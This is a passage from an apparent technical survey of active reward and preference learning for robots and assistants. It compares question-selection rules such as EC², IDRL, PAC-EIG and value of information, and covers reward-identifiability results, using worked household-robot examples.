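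Generalized binary search, a standard rule for noiseless answers, picks the question that is expected to rule out the most probability. Volume removal extends the same rule to noisy answers. Every mug has a 1% chance of being the favourite, so all 100 questions score the same, and the rule may leave the chipped mug until last. If it does, the robot keeps asking until it finds the favourite, which takes about 50 questions on average, or n/2 for n mugs. Asking in random order would lower the average to about 34. Information gain does not help to choose either, because every question yields 0.081 bits.

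Generalized binary search would be a good rule if the robot had to identify the favourite. The expected number of questions would then be at most ln(1/p) + 1 times that of the best possible strategy, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. The rule does badly here because most of what the robot learns is irrelevant to the chipped mug.

Golovin and colleagues' own algorithm is called EC², short for equivalence class edge cutting. With noiseless answers it works as follows:

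1. Group the hypotheses by the decision that is best under them.
2. Link every two hypotheses that belong to different groups, and give each link a weight equal to the product of their probabilities.
3. For each question, work out which hypotheses each possible answer would rule out. An answer cuts a link if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses.
4. Ask the question with the highest expected weight of cut links per unit of cost.
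5. Repeat until no links remain, which means that the same decision is best under every remaining hypothesis.

In the mug example, 99 links connect the hypothesis that the chipped mug is the favourite to the other hypotheses. Each link weighs 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so together they weigh 0.0099. Asking about the chipped mug cuts all of them, whatever the answer. Asking about another mug cuts all of them if the owner says yes, which has a 1% chance, and only one if the owner says no. The expected weight cut by that question is 0.000198, one fiftieth as much, so EC² selects the chipped mug question first.

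Golovin and colleagues prove that

expected cost of EC² ≤ (2 ln(1/p) + 1) × expected cost of the best strategy

For 100 equally likely hypotheses, the factor is about 10. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. The proof of the factor relies on the fact that the expected weight a question cuts never rises as answers accumulate, a property that information gain lacks.

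Simpler rules would also have worked in the mug example. One-step value of information picks the chipped mug at once, and so does information gain if the learner measures it on the two decision groups instead of the 100 hypotheses. But Golovin and colleagues construct other problems in which each rule needs on the order of n/log n times as many questions as the best strategy, because some questions are useful only in combination.

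EC² handles noisy answers by treating each combination of a hypothesis and a pattern of errors as a separate hypothesis. It groups these combinations by the decision the learner would make after asking every question. The learner can stop once all the remaining combinations lead to the same decision, even if it still cannot tell which reward function is true. Because the number of combinations may be enormous, there is also a fast approximation, EffECXtive. It picks the question expected to most reduce 1 − Σ P(group)², the chance that two independent draws from the posterior fall in different groups.

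One experiment tested EffECXtive on finding out which of four economic theories best describes how a person chooses between gambles. The people were simulated and sometimes answered against their own theory. With the theories' parameters fixed, EffECXtive identified the right theory significantly more accurately than information gain did, and information gain did better than random questions. The one-step value of information did worse than random questions, probably because one noisy reply seldom changes which theory is most probable, so many useful questions appear to be worth nothing. When the parameters were uncertain too, information gain did marginally better than EffECXtive.

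### When more than one action will do

EC² puts every hypothesis in exactly one group, although several actions may be good enough under the same hypothesis. Someone in the mood for a horror film will be happy with many of them. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) gives each action a decision region, the set of hypotheses under which it would succeed, and allows the regions to overlap. The learner can stop as soon as all the remaining hypotheses lie inside one region.

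Even if every pair of hypotheses shares an acceptable decision, there may be no decision that suits them all. Suppose a robot has three hypotheses about where its owner will accept a banana: on the top or middle shelf, on the middle or bottom shelf, or on the top or bottom shelf. Any two of these have a shelf in common, so an algorithm that only compares pairs would stop asking questions, even though no shelf suits all three.

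Javdani and colleagues' algorithm, Hyperedge Cutting, therefore links hypotheses in larger sets. It links every set of k hypotheses that do not all fit into one region, and an answer that rules out any member cuts the link. The value of k can be one more than the largest number of regions that any hypothesis belongs to. Each banana hypothesis lies in two regions, so k is 3 and the algorithm links all three hypotheses. The algorithm's cost is now guaranteed to be at most k ln(1/p) + 1 times that of the best strategy. EC² is the case k = 2, where no regions overlap.

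In one experiment, a simulated user had one of 1,682 films in mind, and the learner had to find a category that contained it. For each question, the learner showed the user two films and asked which was closer to the target. With eight categories and every film in two of them, Hyperedge Cutting needed 6.7 questions on average, compared with 8 for EC², 8.5 for generalized binary search and 10.3 for the one-step value of information. With twelve categories and every film in four of them, the averages were 5.3, 6.4, 7.4 and 8.8, in the same order. The researchers let EC² and generalized binary search stop under the same condition as Hyperedge Cutting.

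The advantage over value of information disappeared when a robot had to press a button on a microwave oven without knowing exactly where the oven was. The robot could feel for the oven before choosing a push, and the two rules needed practically the same number of touches. Javdani and colleagues attributed this to the task being short, since two or three touches were usually enough. Looking only one step ahead does little harm in such a short task. Their algorithm also assumes noiseless answers, and its running time grows exponentially with k. With twelve film categories, it took 0.026 seconds at k = 2 but up to two minutes at k = 5.

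### Asking about the difference between two policies

A robot that acts over many steps chooses between policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation. There are usually far too many policies to give each one a decision region. Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed a way round this in 2020, which Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe. Their rule looks for two hypotheses that are both fairly likely and would be costly to confuse. For hypotheses A and B, with reward functions R_A and R_B, let ξ_A and ξ_B be the trajectories that are best under each. The score is

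P(A) · P(B) · [R_A(ξ_A) − R_A(ξ_B) + R_B(ξ_B) − R_B(ξ_A)]

R_A(ξ_A) − R_A(ξ_B) is the regret, or lost reward, if A is true and the robot acts on B. The other two terms give the regret for the opposite mistake. The robot finds the pair with the highest score and asks the person to choose between ξ_A and ξ_B. If fast and careful carrying each have a probability of 0.5 and each mistake loses 1 unit of reward, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 0.5. If the robot is unsure only whether its owner prefers careful carrying slightly or strongly, the same trajectory is best under both hypotheses and the score is zero.

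This maximum-regret rule requires the robot to work out the best trajectory for any reward function, and the robot can only ask for comparisons of complete trajectories. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) removes the restriction on questions. In its introductory example, a robot collects food for someone whose tastes it does not know. The robot can make only four moves on a small grid with walls, and it can ask the person to rate any of four foods. Two policies could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the choice between them depends only on the apple and the corn. A robot trying to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four foods, but asking about the apple and the corn is enough to choose the policy.

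Their method, IDRL, finds such questions by first drawing several reward functions from the posterior and working out a good policy for each. These are the policies that might be best under the current posterior. IDRL picks the two whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, then chooses the question with the highest information gain about that difference. It updates the posterior with the answer and repeats the process.

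In the food example, the cherry's reward cancels when the robot subtracts one policy's total from the other's, leaving r(apple) − r(corn). If these two rewards are independent and each has variance 1, the difference has variance 2. An exact rating of the apple reduces that variance to 1, and an exact rating of the corn then reduces it to 0. Rating the cherry or the pear instead would leave the variance at 2.

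The researchers could have asked for information about which policy is best, ignoring how much better it is. They rejected this because a learner would have to track a probability for every possible policy and might use questions to choose between policies that earn almost the same.

In one test of IDRL with simulated feedback, a swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the learner asked for ratings of short clips. After 20 questions, the policy learned with IDRL had a regret of 2.4, compared with 13.3 for information gain about the whole reward function and 11.8 for random questions. For a four-legged robot in a similar corridor, the regrets were 2.2 with IDRL, 17.2 with information gain and 15 with random questions. The questions chosen by information gain were spread over the whole corridor, including stretches that did not matter for improving the policy. IDRL's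 questions began near the starting point and moved farther along as the robot learned to move. IDRL found better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function.

The benefit was less consistent elsewhere. In a simple driving task, IDRL was only slightly better than information gain. A version for neural networks learned faster on average across a set of standard movement tasks, but did worse than random questions on a few of them. IDRL also takes much more computation because it has to keep finding new policies. In the corridor tasks it ran for about 40 hours, while the other methods took two or three. Computing the candidate policies only once, at the start, cut this to 10–20 hours and still gave lower regret than the alternatives.

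### Choosing which demonstrations to request

A person can also show a robot what to do. In active inverse reinforcement learning, the learner chooses a starting situation, the person acts in it, and the learner infers the reward function from what the person does. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how the learner can choose the wrong situation. In one situation, the reward is either 5 or 7 for one action and 1 for the other, so the learner already knows which action is better. In another, the reward for each of two actions is either 2 or 3, and the learner does not know which is better.

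A rule that Manuel Lopes and colleagues proposed in 2009 scores a situation by the learner's uncertainty about how often the person would choose each action. In this example, it gives 1 bit to the situation where the best action is already known and 0.86 bits to the other, so the learner requests a demonstration in the first, which cannot improve its policy. The demonstration would also reveal little about the reward, because the person takes the better action more than 99.9% of the time whether its reward is 5 or 7.

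Bajgar and colleagues' score, PAC-EIG, measures information about the mistakes in the learner's current policy. For each situation s and alternative action a, the possible mistake is

max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, π(s)))

where π(s) is the action that the policy takes, and Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The learner labels the policy's choice "correct" if this loss is zero, "approximately correct" if it is below a small threshold, and "not correct" otherwise. PAC-EIG requests the demonstration with the highest expected information gain about these labels. Once the learner knows that an action is worse than the policy's choice, it gains nothing by finding out how much worse.

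PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A policy meets this standard if its regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The researchers prove that while no policy meets the standard, some situation always offers at least a minimum amount of information. Because the learner's initial uncertainty is finite, the learner must eventually reach the standard. But their formula for the expected number of demonstrations is very loose. For a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, ε = δ = 0.1, β = 4 and a discount rate of 0.9 (each step counts a tenth less than the one before), it gives more than a trillion demonstrations.

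In practice the learner needed far fewer demonstrations. On a ten-by-ten grid with random rewards and only two possible starting squares, the researchers tested a version of PAC-EIG that weights each possible mistake by how often the policy visits the square. It met the standard for ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 demonstrations of a single move, and by then its policies had no regret. Information gain about the reward function left more regret, but so did PAC-EIG without the weighting, so the advantage on this grid came from ignoring squares that the robot would rarely visit. On a smaller grid where the robot could start anywhere, learning about the reward and learning about the policy's mistakes worked equally well.

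### Letting the designer say which differences matter

Instead of building one purpose into the score, Ellis and colleagues let the designer supply it. The designer chooses an alignment metric f(h, h′), a number for how alike two reward functions are in the respects that matter. The learner then picks the question that should leave its remaining hypotheses as alike as possible:

score(q) = Σ E[P(y | q, h) · P(y | q, h′) · f(h, h′)] / P(y | q)

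The sum runs over the possible answers, and E averages over two hypotheses drawn independently from the current posterior. Multiplying f by the answer's probability under each hypothesis gives more weight to pairs that predict that answer. The result is the average alignment between two hypotheses drawn from the posterior after the answer.

A simple metric f is 0 if the same action is best under both hypotheses and −1 otherwise. With even odds on fast and careful carrying, two hypotheses drawn at random have different best actions half the time, so the average alignment is −0.5. After a reply that is 90% accurate, this probability falls to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the average rises to −0.18. If the robot is unsure only about how strongly its owner prefers careful carrying, the alignment is already 0, the maximum, and no question can raise it. With this metric, the score ranks questions exactly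 as EffECXtive does. Setting f to the logarithm of the posterior probability of h turns the score back into information gain.

Ellis and colleagues tried three metrics:

- The log-likelihood metric counts two reward functions as alike if each predicts the choices that a person with the other would make, over a chosen set of comparisons.
- EPIC distance, which other researchers had developed, ignores differences between reward functions that can never change which policy is best.
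- The ρ-projection turns each reward function into probabilities of choosing each trajectory in a chosen set, and compares the probabilities.

In all three of their experiments, the learner asked its questions in one setting and had to use the answers in another. One experiment used artificial trajectories with 15 features, ten of which had a different distribution in the new setting. In another, the learner had to work out where a simulated robot arm should hold a spoon for a patient. It asked about one model of arm, but a different model would do the feeding. In the third, the learner had to judge the quality of writing. It asked for comparisons of comments from a Reddit forum about veterinary questions, and the researchers tested what it had learned on comments from a philosophy forum. In every experiment, the new score led to better alignment than information gain did, whichever metric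 the learner used.

The experiments used simulated people who gave the answer that matched their reward function about 95% of the time. The researchers judged the results by the same metrics the learner used to choose its questions, and did not measure how well a robot would act on what it had learned. On the Reddit data, choosing questions by log-likelihood eventually gave better results on the ρ-projection metric than choosing them by the ρ-projection itself. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this may be because the learner looks only one question ahead.

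### Value of information and information gain in the same assistant

In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared value of information directly with information gain. They built REVOIR, an assistant that uses value of information to decide whether to ask a question or act, and REIGN, which is identical except that it uses information gain. Both had to answer ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes.

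In both versions, a language model proposes five interpretations of the request and rates how well each fits the conversation so far. It then drafts five clarifying questions and simulates the user's reply to each under every interpretation. REVOIR estimates how good its final answer would be after each reply, while REIGN estimates how certain it would be about the interpretation. Both subtract a penalty for messages longer than a set number of words, and ask only if the best question scores higher than answering at once. A third assistant, entropy thresholding, uses the same interpretations but applies no length penalty and asks until its certainty passes a fixed level.

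With GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, REIGN and entropy thresholding were about as accurate as REVOIR when the assistant's first answer ended the conversation, with REIGN slightly ahead, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When the user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR was more accurate than both and needed fewer questions and corrections.

The researchers varied the word limits only with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The table gives average results for their tightest limits (100 words per assistant message and 50 per user message) and their loosest (400 and 200). A language model graded correctness from 0 to 1.

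| Assistant | Questions, first answer final | Correctness | Questions and corrections, user can correct | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, tight limits | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| REIGN, tight limits | 1.96 | 0.526 | 3.63 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR, loose limits | 5.57 | 0.553 | 3.85 | 0.562 |
| REIGN, loose limits | 9.06 | 0.536 | 10.21 | 0.556 |
| Entropy thresholding | 3.86 | 0.522 | 11.86 | 0.541 |
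| No questions | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

With loose limits, REIGN asked nearly the maximum of ten questions per conversation. Becoming surer of the interpretation raised its score even when the answer would not improve. The counts may depend on how REIGN weighs certainty against words, but under tight limits, when the first answer was final, the two assistants asked almost the same number of questions and REVOIR was still slightly more correct.

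The differences in correctness are small, even relative to the short usable scale. A model that had seen the reference answer and reworded it scored only 0.619. When users could make corrections, REIGN also achieved the highest correctness of any assistant, 0.577 with intermediate limits, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections. REVOIR's best result was 0.569 with 3.6. In this experiment, the advantage of using value of information is therefore mainly that it requires fewer questions.

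Under tight limits, REVOIR also asked fewer questions when users could correct it, averaging 1.00 instead of 1.94, while REIGN's average rose from 1.96 to 2.24. The users were simulated, but nine human annotators agreed with them on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations.

When the researchers let Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, reason and answer directly, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. Such answers scored higher than those of any assistant that asked questions. An answer that covers every interpretation makes the interpretations decision-equivalent, like the padded trolley. However, the grading did not penalise length, and a user who wanted one name might not welcome a list.

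The researchers also tested REVOIR as a household planner that prepared breakfasts in a simulated kitchen for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. When its prompt included other people's preferences as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new people's preferences after about two questions. A model that always asked satisfied 50.8% after 22 questions, and a model trained for the task satisfied 42.9% after 9.5.

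The kitchen tests did not include REIGN, so we cannot tell from these results how much of the gain came from value of information. Much of it came from how REVOIR stored its beliefs. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50% of new people's preferences when it kept a separate probability for each preference. When it kept probabilities for complete sets of preferences instead, it satisfied 33% to 36%, no more than an ordinary prompting method that did not calculate the value of questions.

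### The case for learning the whole reward function

A learner can skip irrelevant questions only if it knows which decisions lie ahead. Suppose the robot has never found out whether its owner prefers careful carrying by 1 unit or by 3, because the answer made no difference to its decisions. Now it has to carry soup, and carrying it carefully would lose 2 units because the soup would get cold. Careful carrying is now 1 unit worse than fast carrying under the first hypothesis and 1 unit better under the second. With even odds, both styles have the same expected payoff, and knowing the truth would be worth 0.5 units. That is as much as a noiseless answer about carrying style was worth when the robot knew nothing.

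Lindner and colleagues designed IDRL to find a good policy for one environment, and they acknowledge that it might not be the best way to learn a reward function that carries over to others. They see it as adding to existing methods rather than replacing them. Sometimes the goal is to learn the reward function itself, as when scientists use inverse reinforcement learning to study what motivates mice in a maze. Bajgar and colleagues recommend information gain about the reward for such cases.

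Information gain is not always the better choice when the learner will face new tasks, though. In Ellis and colleagues' experiments, the learner had to apply its answers in a new setting, and information gain did worse than scores that took that setting into account. Information gain gives equal weight to every parameter of the reward function, however rarely that parameter will matter. A designer who knows roughly which tasks the robot will face can average a question's value over them, and Lindner and colleagues suggest extending IDRL in a similar way.

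It also matters whether the robot can ask later. If the owner will be home when the soup is ready, the robot can wait until then and may never need to ask; otherwise it has to ask beforehand. Suppose the robot gets only one chance to ask whether the vase matters, while it is working in a room without the vase. The answer is of no use in that room, so a robot that considers only the present task won't ask, and it still won't know the answer when it reaches the room with the vase.

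## Hypotheses that call for different actions but give the same answers

The household robot now carries its tray into the room with the vase, which stands beside the shortest route. The robot can take this shortcut or a detour around the vase. The reward for the shortcut is 1 if the vase does not matter to the owner and −10 if it does, while the reward for the detour is 0 in both cases. The best action now depends on which vase hypothesis is true, but both hypotheses predict the same answers because every question in the query set still shows a room without the vase.

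At even odds, the shortcut has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5, so the robot takes the detour and gets 0. If it knew whether the vase mattered, it would take the shortcut only when the vase did not matter, for an expected payoff of 0.5. Perfect information about the vase is therefore worth 0.5, but every question the robot can ask is worth 0.

Let p be the probability that the vase matters. The shortcut's expected payoff is (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p, so the robot should take it only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%. No answer can change p, so the robot's choice depends on the designer's starting guess. A robot that starts with p at 50% will always take the detour, and one that starts at 1% will always take the shortcut, even if their owners have given the same ten thousand answers.

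The value of perfect information is 1 − p when p is above 1/11 and 10p when p is below. It does not show which route is right, because it is 0.5 both at p = 50%, where the robot takes the detour, and at p = 5%, where it takes the shortcut. It is highest, at 0.91, when p is exactly 1/11 and the two routes have the same expected payoff.

### Reachable and unreachable value

Questions can reveal which group of answer-equivalent hypotheses contains the true one, but they cannot separate the hypotheses within that group. The value of perfect information therefore has two parts:

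reachable value = E(max E(U | group)) − max E(U)

unreachable value = E(max U) − E(max E(U | group))

E(max E(U | group)), which appears in both lines, is the expected payoff of a learner that knows the group and takes the action with the highest average reward within it. The reachable value is the learner's gain from finding out the group. No series of questions can be worth more, because the answers depend on the hypothesis only through its group. If asking is free, enough questions will bring the learner arbitrarily close to the reachable value. The unreachable value is the further gain from then learning the hypothesis itself.

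Suppose the robot enters the room with the vase before it has asked anything. It must choose a carrying style and a route, and the two payoffs add up. If it acts without asking, it can expect 0.5 from the carrying style and 0 from the detour. Knowing the group, and therefore the right carrying style, would raise the expected total to 1. Knowing the hypothesis would raise it to 1.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 1.0, but the robot can gain only half of that by asking questions, because the answers can identify the group but not the hypothesis within it.

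| Decision | Value of perfect information | Reachable | Unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying style, in a room without the vase | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Route past the vase, carrying style already known | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Carrying style and route together | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before it asks any questions, the robot has the same 1 bit of uncertainty about the vase in both rooms. Resolving that uncertainty has a value of 0 in the room without the vase and 0.5 in the room with it, so a robot that tracks only entropy cannot tell when its uncertainty starts to matter.

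A question about one subject can help with a decision about another. Suppose the designer believes that 95% of owners who want careful carrying care about the vase, but only 5% of those who want speed do. The robot still starts with even odds that the vase matters. Assume the owner answers without noise. If the answer is "fast", the chance that the vase matters falls to 5% and the shortcut has an expected payoff of 0.45. If the answer is "careful", the robot takes the detour. The carrying-style question is now worth 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 for the choice of route, and the unreachable value falls from 0.5 to 0.275. But this gain depends entirely on the designer's belief about the two kinds of owner. The robot cannot test that belief from the owner's answers, because they never change the odds on the vase within either group.

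The unreachable value is also the most that a new kind of question could add. Once the robot knows the carrying style, a noiseless question about the vase would be worth the full 0.5, and a noisy one would be worth less. If the owner's effort to move the vase and record a new clip would outweigh a gain of 0.5, the robot should settle for the detour.

### Harmless equivalences

An equivalence does no harm if the unreachable value is zero, meaning that each group has an action that is best under every hypothesis in the group. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) apply a similar test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They count a source of data as good enough for a purpose if any two reward functions that produce the same data also lead to the same result, such as the same set of best policies.

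Multiplying every reward by the same positive number usually passes this test. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to stating rewards in cents instead of dollars. The multiplier matters only if the robot must weigh the reward against something on a separate scale. For example, doubling every reward doubles the value of each question, so it could change whether a question is worth bothering the owner with.

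Adding a constant is also harmless, as long as every option receives it equally often. Comparing ten-second clips cannot reveal an extra point per second, because both clips gain ten points. But if the robot can later choose how long a job takes, the extra points could lead it to prolong the job.

Potential shaping is a less obvious case. It gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by

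γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate. If the hallway has a potential of 5 and every other place has 0, the robot receives a bonus when it enters the hallway and pays it back, allowing for the discount, when it leaves. Over a complete journey the bonuses and repayments cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on where the journey began. All journeys from the same starting point therefore keep their order. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best.

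Skalse and colleagues show that if people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model with a known β, unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories in one environment determine the reward function except for potential shaping and the rewards for moves the robot can never make there. Not knowing the rewards for those moves does no harm until the robot goes somewhere else, as when it enters the room with the vase.

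Hypotheses that fit the same demonstrations can call for different actions in a new environment. Suppose a trolley spills half the time when it crosses a doorstep, and its owner always avoids the doorstep, for a reward of 0. A clean crossing might be worth 2 and a spill −4, or both might be worth −1. Crossing averages −1 under both hypotheses, so the owner's behaviour fits either one. In a house with level floors, where the trolley never spills, crossing is worth 2 under the first hypothesis and −1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function can fit such behaviour perfectly and still be arbitrarily wrong wherever a new environment responds differently to the robot's actions. Their proof applies when the reward depends on where an action leads, and not just on the action itself. Comparing a clip of a spill with a clip of a clean crossing would separate the two hypotheses.

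### Features that never vary, or always vary together

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, there is an exact test for answer-equivalence. Write φ(A) for the list of features of option A. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a known β above zero, two sets of weights w and w′ are answer-equivalent if

(w − w′) · (φ(A) − φ(B)) = 0 for every query that compares A with B

One way to satisfy this condition is for a feature to have the same value in both options of every query, so that its weight cancels. If the vase stood in every clip but the robot always passed it at a distance of two metres, the answers would reveal as little about that feature as if the vase were absent.

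Hypotheses can also give the same answers when two features always change together. Suppose the owner's laptop and handwritten notes lie side by side on a desk, so every path stays equally far from both. The answers can then reveal only the sum of the two weights. A weight of 5 on the laptop and 0 on the notes predicts the same answers as 0 on the laptop and 5 on the notes. The difference starts to matter when the owner takes the laptop to the sofa, because the robot should then keep away from the sofa under the first hypothesis and from the desk under the second.

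The same algebra shows which decisions are safe. A choice between two actions depends on the difference between their features. If the robot can build that difference by adding and subtracting multiples of the feature differences in its queries, all answer-equivalent hypotheses agree on which action is better. The shortcut and the detour differ in their distance from the vase, and no combination of vase-free queries produces that difference. A designer can run this check before the robot asks any questions, but its reliability depends on the feature list and the answer model.

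Noiseless answers create a further problem because they reveal only the order of the options. Clips A, B and C might be worth 0, 1 and 3, or 0, 2 and 3, as in an earlier example. Suppose the robot must choose between B and an action that leads to A or C with equal probability. The gamble is worth 1.5, which is better than B under the first hypothesis and worse under the second. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues single out noiseless comparisons as an exception among common sources of data. Most of the others are enough to find the best policy, provided the environment stays the same.

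### Biases traded against goals

The owner's answers depend on both what they want and how they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a "planner", the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function could have produced that behaviour if paired with the right planner.

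Three extreme explanations fit any behaviour: the person could want nothing and follow a fixed routine, want exactly what they do and do it perfectly, or hate everything they do and always make the worst possible choice. Similarly, an owner who picks the careful clip could want careful carrying, or could want speed and reliably pick the clip they like less. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same ambiguity, since changing the sign of every reward and of β leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. Learners avoid it by requiring β to be zero or larger, which is a sensible assumption about people but one that no answer could establish.

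Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Reversing the sign of both adds very little to the program, so the explanation in which the person wants the opposite is almost as simple as the original. The three extreme explanations are close to the simplest possible, because each requires little more than a description of the behaviour.

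A realistic explanation is probably longer. It would have to specify the size of each bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this last step and give qualitative arguments for it. Their result about reversed signs does not depend on it, although both results assume a reasonable programming language.

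If any reward function might be the true one, every policy the robot could follow risks at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function. Showing the person more environments may not help, because an unrestricted planner can explain their behaviour there too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone cannot supply. They point out that people often agree about each other's irrationality, so people must share such assumptions.

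This argument is strongest against a learner that assumes almost nothing about people. A learner that requires β to be positive has already ruled out the perverse owner. It can still confuse an owner who does not care about a feature with one who cares but was not looking at it, but it can do something about that confusion.

### Asking about new environments

When a feature never varies, the most direct fix is to show clips that differ in it. Once the robot can show its owner clips of the shortcut and the detour, with the vase in place, the two vase hypotheses predict opposite answers.

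Amin and Singh studied how much a learner can find out by choosing the environments in which it watches a person act. They assume that the person always acts optimally. In their most generous setting, the learner can make any action lead anywhere, with any probability, and it learns what each of several places is worth to the person:

1. It pairs the places off and sees which of each pair the person prefers. One environment can test every pair at once, so each new environment halves the number of candidates for the best place. The learner finds the worst place in the same way.
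2. For every other place, it lets the person choose between staying there and taking a gamble between the best place and the worst.
3. It adjusts the odds of each gamble until the person is indifferent. A place that is as good as a 30% chance of the best place and a 70% chance of the worst has a reward of 0.3, on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1.

The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of places to the permitted error. For 100 places and an error of 0.01, the learner needs about 21 environments: seven to find the best place, seven to find the worst, and seven to adjust the gambles. Only the zero point and unit of the reward scale remain unknown, and neither affects which actions are best.

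Real learners cannot redesign the world so freely. In a simulated experiment, the learner could only put walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10 to the simulated person, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. After a single maze, the largest error on any square was more than 5 with every method tried. After 25 mazes, it was 0.27 if the learner chose each maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible, and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. The random methods also appeared to stop improving, probably because the additional mazes they produced added little new information.

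*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) does something similar with comparisons. A delivery robot generates hypothetical maps, for example by turning grass into gravel. On each map, it draws several different hypotheses from its posterior, finds the best route under each, and scores every pair of routes by information gain. It then searches over possible maps for the one with the most informative pair.

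They tested this method, CRED, on ten simulated users with different preferences about terrain. The robot asked its questions about one map and imagined variations of it, then planned routes on other maps. Its routes earned 0.70% less than the best possible reward, compared with 4.43% less for the best existing method. On a street network the shortfalls were 0.01% and 0.33%, but that difference was not statistically significant. On the terrain maps, neither half of the method alone improved on the best existing method. Comparing the best routes under different hypotheses without new maps gave a shortfall of 4.54%, and using new maps with a different way of generating routes gave 4.77%.

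New environments can separate features that never varied or always varied together. For instance, a robot could ask about a laptop on the sofa with the notes still on the desk. But Tung and colleagues assume that the robot already knows which features matter. If it has no feature for the vase, its search for informative maps won't favor maps that include one. New environments also don't solve the problem of perverse or biased choosers, because a person's planner can be as misleading on an imaginary map as on a real one. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that watching experts in environments that respond differently to their actions can identify the reward function up to a constant, but only under certain conditions.

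### Comparing candidate reward functions

A learner that cannot change the environment may still be able to ask about more of the behaviour possible in it. Mindermann and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who is setting up an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In the training example, the best choice is a nonstop daytime flight for $7. Once she penalises layovers, the assistant picks this flight, and she thinks she has finished. Her reward function has no penalty for overnight flights, because she got the right result without one. The assistant later buys a cheap overnight flight that she does not want.

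Their method asks Alice to choose between two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One would buy a daytime flight for $8 and the other an overnight flight for $6. Her choice of the first reveals that she dislikes flying overnight, even though neither flight is the best available. If Alice answers without noise, picking the best of N reward functions has at most N possible outcomes. Comparing them two at a time can reveal their complete order, which has up to N! (N × (N − 1) × … × 1) possibilities.

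In simulations, after as few as five queries, asking about small sets of reward functions led to better choices in new environments than asking for the best of the full set. Asking about the full set was more informative at first, when the learner still had to find the best behaviour, but repeating that question could not reveal how the other behaviours ranked. The method could also learn reward functions with hundreds of interactions between features while showing the designer only simple weighted sums. All the designers were simulated, so the experiments did not test whether people can judge such comparisons.

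This remedy distinguishes hypotheses that agree on the best behaviour but rank the alternatives differently. It does not help with the vase, because in a room without one, changing a candidate's weight on the vase does not change the behaviour the owner sees. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot infer the weight of a feature missing from the training environment. They suggest designing new environments for this, as in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which uses several tasks to identify what a single task leaves undetermined.

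### Asking for choices under risk

Even a question about the vase may reveal only that the owner would rather not see it broken. Suppose that, compared with a detour, a shortcut is worth 1 to the owner if the vase survives and either −10 or −100 if it breaks. An owner who answers without error will prefer a detour to a broken vase in both cases. The robot can instead ask whether to take a shortcut with a 5% chance of breaking the vase. If breaking it is worth −10, the shortcut has an expected payoff of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 and the owner says yes. If breaking it is worth −100, the expected payoff is 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 and the owner says no.

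*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analyses how decisions made under uncertainty reveal preferences. In one example, an official must decide whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test has shown that the traveller is healthy, no official would order quarantine, so the decision reveals nothing about the official's priorities. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the official weighs freedom of movement against public health.

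Let c be the cost of quarantining a healthy person and 1 − c the cost of releasing a sick one. An official who minimises expected cost orders quarantine when the probability of illness is at least c. The learner can therefore find c by looking for the probability at which the decisions change. To estimate c within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (d · ε)

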